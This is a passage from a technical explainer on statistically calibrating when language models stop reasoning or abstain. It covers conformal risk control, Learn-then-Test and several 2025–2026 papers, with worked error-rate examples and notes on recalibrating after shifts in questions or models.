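| 95% | 210 | 22 | 268 |
| 90% | 255 | 30 | 215 |
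| 85% | 280 | 36 | 184 |
| 80% | 300 | 44 | 156 |
| 75% | 312 | 53 | 135 |

At the 80% threshold, the system answered 8.8% of the questions wrongly. The true rate could still be above 10%, and picking the loosest threshold that seems to meet the target makes it more likely that the chosen threshold's measured error rate is low by chance.

**Conformal risk control**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, makes a small allowance for this. The developer adds one imaginary wrong answer and requires

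(wrong answers + 1) / (500 + 1) ≤ 10%.

This allows 49 wrong answers, so the developer can use the 80% threshold. The extra answer stands for the answer to the next question a user asks, and the developer counts it as wrong because its outcome isn't known yet. If that question comes from the same source as the other 500, it is equally likely to be any of the 501. So if at most 10% of the 501 end in a wrong answer, the chance that the next question does is also at most 10%.

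The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 500 questions that the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still lead to a threshold with a true rate of 11% or 12%. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) limits the chance of that. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is above 10%. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few wrong answers if the rate were exactly 10%, and the developer certifies the threshold if the p-value is small enough. At the 5% level, a single threshold can have at most 38 wrong answers to be certified, because a true rate of 10% would produce 38 or fewer about 4% of the time and 39 or fewer about 5.5% of the time.

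A developer who tries five thresholds must account for the extra chances of certifying a bad one. With a Bonferroni correction, each threshold must pass at the 1% level, which lowers the limit to 34 wrong answers. **Fixed-sequence testing** keeps the full 5% level for each threshold. The developer fixes an order in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each threshold in turn, stopping at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

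| Method | Most wrong answers allowed | Threshold chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | 80% | 300 |
| Learn-then-Test, fixed sequence | 38 | 85% | 280 |
| Learn-then-Test, Bonferroni | 34 | 90% | 255 |

These limits apply to the false-claim rate. The false share at the 80% threshold is 44 out of 344, or 12.8%. Learn-then-Test can control the false share if the developer tests errors among just the answered questions. Here it would certify none of the five thresholds for a 10% limit on the false share. Even the strictest has 22 wrong answers out of 232, or 9.5%, which is too close to 10% to rule out an underlying false share above 10%.

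### When a stricter threshold makes the answer worse

Conformal risk control assumes that raising the threshold never creates a wrong answer. This holds if the system only filters finished answers, but it can fail when the threshold decides how long the model thinks. A model might have the right answer at 80% confidence, continue because the threshold is 90%, and end with a wrong answer at 92%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error rate can then far exceed the target. They fix this by counting a question as wrong at a given threshold if the system gets it wrong at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can hold without the assumption if the method is stable, which roughly means that adding one calibration question would barely change the error rate at the threshold it chooses. Learn-then-Test doesn't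 need the assumption, because it tests each threshold separately.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, avoid the problem by filtering finished answers. Their system generates one answer, averages how improbable the least likely tenth of its tokens were, and withholds the answer if that average is above a threshold. On Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to work within about 4,000 tokens answered 30.3% of the questions wrongly. Calibrating the threshold to a target of 6.5% reduced this to 5.8%, but it reduced right answers from about 29% to 17%, and roughly a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong. On DAPO, another set of mathematics problems, the system answered 7.1% of the questions wrongly with the same target, and this small excess could be due to chance.

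### Deciding when to give up

A system that stops only at high confidence uses its entire budget on most questions it can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold that rises as the model thinks. The system answers if confidence reaches the upper threshold and gives up if confidence falls below the lower one.

Each threshold has its own error target. The upper threshold's error is a wrong answer given at an early stop, and the lower threshold's error is the share of the remaining steps at which the model would have had the right answer. Giving up can't raise the false-claim rate, since it only removes answers, but it can raise the false share. If a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the lower threshold removes 40 right and 5 wrong, the false share rises from 20% (20 of 100) to 27% (15 of 55).

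Wang and colleagues allow for sampling error by adding √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of labelled questions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 competition problems, drawing 50 for calibration in each of 40 random splits. Without the allowance, the average error met the target but many individual splits exceeded it; adding the allowance kept errors on the remaining problems below the target.

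But the allowance makes strict targets impossible with so few questions. At 95% confidence and n = 50, it is 17 percentage points, so even a threshold with no errors would fail a 10% target. With 500 questions, it is 5.5 points. The binomial test used in the first example is less conservative and would accept one error in 50 for a 10% target, but a 5% target would still need at least 59 questions, as with E-valuator. The experiments also did not correct for the number of candidates tried. With 100 candidates and 50 questions, a Bonferroni correction would raise the allowance from 17 points to 28.

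The lower threshold helped more when more of the questions were unsolvable. Wang and colleagues mixed solvable and unsolvable questions in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold alone provided most of the token savings. With more unsolvable questions, confidence in many runs never reached the upper threshold and the runs continued to the token limit, so adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

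### Agreeing with the full-length answer

Some methods aim only to return the answer the model would have given after thinking for its full budget. This requires no answer key, but the full-budget answer may be wrong.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations and used Learn-then-Test to set the stopping threshold. One classifier predicted whether the current answer was correct, and another predicted whether it matched the answer the model would give after its full reasoning. They used 500 questions for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. The method cut thinking by up to 60% on the test questions, with little effect on accuracy, and by up to 20% on three other benchmarks.

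The correctness classifier was overconfident, which Wu and colleagues attribute to test questions that the model could not solve at any length. The agreement classifier kept much closer to its error targets because it can succeed on such questions if the model reaches its final wrong answer early. If full-length thinking is right 60% of the time and early stopping changes 5% of the answers, between 35% and 45% of the answers will be wrong.

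*MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to majority voting. The software starts 512 chains of thought in parallel, regularly interrupts each one to get its current answer, and estimates how likely that answer is to change. It stops when no rival answer seems able to catch up. Suppose one answer leads by 300 votes to 150, and only 100 of the leader's chains are still running. Each chain that switches to the rival narrows the lead by two votes. If each has a 20% chance of changing its answer, the expected loss is at most 40 votes, and the strict version of the rule adds a margin of 43 for bad luck at a 5% risk. The total of 83 is below the lead of 150, so the software can stop. If each had a 60% chance of changing, the total would be 163 and the chains would keep running.

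Across three models and three mathematics competitions, MARS used 25% to 47% fewer tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points. It runs 16 chains to completion on each question to estimate the chance that a chain will change its answer. The guarantee applies only to the strict version, which uses the true probabilities, and it assumes that chains change their answers independently. The version that produced these results uses estimated probabilities and drops the extra margin.

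Stopping when the vote can no longer change is safer than stopping when it looks stable. On one problem, 89% of DeepSeek-R1-8B's chains first gave the same wrong answer, and the right answer overtook it later. A rival method that stopped when the vote looked stable cut the model's accuracy on the HMMT competition from 70% to 35%. MARS kept accuracy at 70%, so 30% of the answers were still wrong.

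Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, use labels to control the share of all questions that a model would get right with full-length thinking but gets wrong when stopped early. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out someone's age. It answered 112 when interrupted after 256 tokens and 109, the correct answer, after 512. It then spent over 500 more tokens confirming this. Stopping at 256 tokens would add this question to the share they control. Questions that the model gets wrong with full-length thinking never count towards that share, however confident the model is in its wrong answer.

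With at most 5% of questions lost, the learned stopping rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average, compared with 20.5% for cutting every question off at one calibrated length. The learned rule did better on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models but often worse on multiple-choice questions.

*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) uses a classifier that updates itself as the model reasons. The classifier's later scores depend on its earlier ones, which would be hard to correct for in theory, but the researchers calibrate the whole process together. They use 1,000 questions for calibration and another 1,000 for testing.

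| Error target | Error on similar questions | Thinking steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 28% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 48% |
| 15% | 15.2% | 58% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 67% |

The small excesses could be chance. But an error here means stopping before the model first reaches the right answer, and the figures exclude questions it never solves. If a model never solves 40 of 100 questions and the method errs on 10% of the other 60, 46 of the 100 answers are wrong.

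| Method | What the target limits |
|---|---|
| Chen and Li | Wrong answers, out of all questions |
| Conformal Thinking, upper threshold | Wrong answers at early stops, out of all questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Stops before the first right answer, out of questions the model eventually solves |
| Dong and colleagues | Right answers lost by stopping early, out of all questions |
| Thought calibration, agreement version | Disagreement with the full-length answer |
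| MARS, strict version | Disagreement with the full vote |

Only Chen and Li's method directly limits the false-claim rate of the whole system. The upper threshold in Conformal Thinking also limits this rate if the system abstains whenever it runs out of budget. CES, Lee and colleagues' calibration-free method, limits none of these quantities.

### Training the model to give better signals

Calibration can make a poor confidence signal safe, but only by setting a threshold so strict that the system rarely stops early. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the signal during training in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They interrupted each chain of thought at several points and sampled answers from each one to see how often the model would be right. A small classifier estimated the model's confidence at the same points. The model earned a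 reward for a correct final answer, plus a bonus if confidence was higher at the points that usually led to right answers than at the others.

Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, this lowered calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.130 to 0.091, while average accuracy barely changed (from 62.1% to 61.8%). On AMC, a set of competition problems, calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.070. But when the researchers applied Learn-then-Test there, the new model's accuracy followed the target more closely, and it used fewer tokens at similar targets. The bonus rewards good ranking rather than correct percentages, and a calibrated threshold needs only good ranking.

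Chen and Li reward only correct answers in training and leave abstention to the calibrated threshold. They show that penalizing wrong answers during training, a more obvious approach, can backfire under a token limit. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a model that gets fewer than half of its answers right on a question scores higher on average by running out of tokens than by answering. It then makes fewer attempts to learn from.

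### When the questions, the search or the model change

A false-claim rate of 10% is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose the system always abstains on half of those questions because they are too hard, and answers 20% of the other half wrongly. If users then ask only questions like those in the other half, the false-claim rate doubles to 20%, even though the questions are easier.

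Stopping rules often miss their error targets on questions unlike those used to calibrate them. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark and used them on another, and the rules exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested thresholds calibrated for a 10% error rate, and the error was between 21% and 33% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions but at most 2.3% on the easier MATH-500. Conformal Thinking stayed below its targets when Wang and colleagues calibrated it on mathematics and tested it on science, or the reverse. Its large allowance for sampling error may have compensated for the change of subject.

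A longer search also needs a new calibration. In the earlier retry example, the false-claim rate rose from 3.8% with one attempt to 34.5% with up to twenty. When Conformal Thinking was calibrated on short chains of thought and then tested on long ones, the lower threshold degraded most, because its schedule depends on the expected length. Most signals degraded less at the upper threshold.

A new model also requires recalibration. As with test suites, an error rate measured on the old model may be too low for the new one, and the same confidence score may correspond to a different chance of being correct. Chen and Li's guarantee requires the developer to choose the model, its sampling settings and its confidence score before calibrating, and not to change them afterwards.

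Recalibration usually solves these problems if labels are available. It brought the loss back under the target in all of Dong and colleagues' pairs, and Chen and Li estimate that recalibrating for a new subject takes a few hundred labelled questions. Open research problems are harder to calibrate for, because nobody has the answers. A developer could calibrate on problems that mathematicians have already solved, but these are probably easier than the open ones, and the model may have seen their solutions in training.
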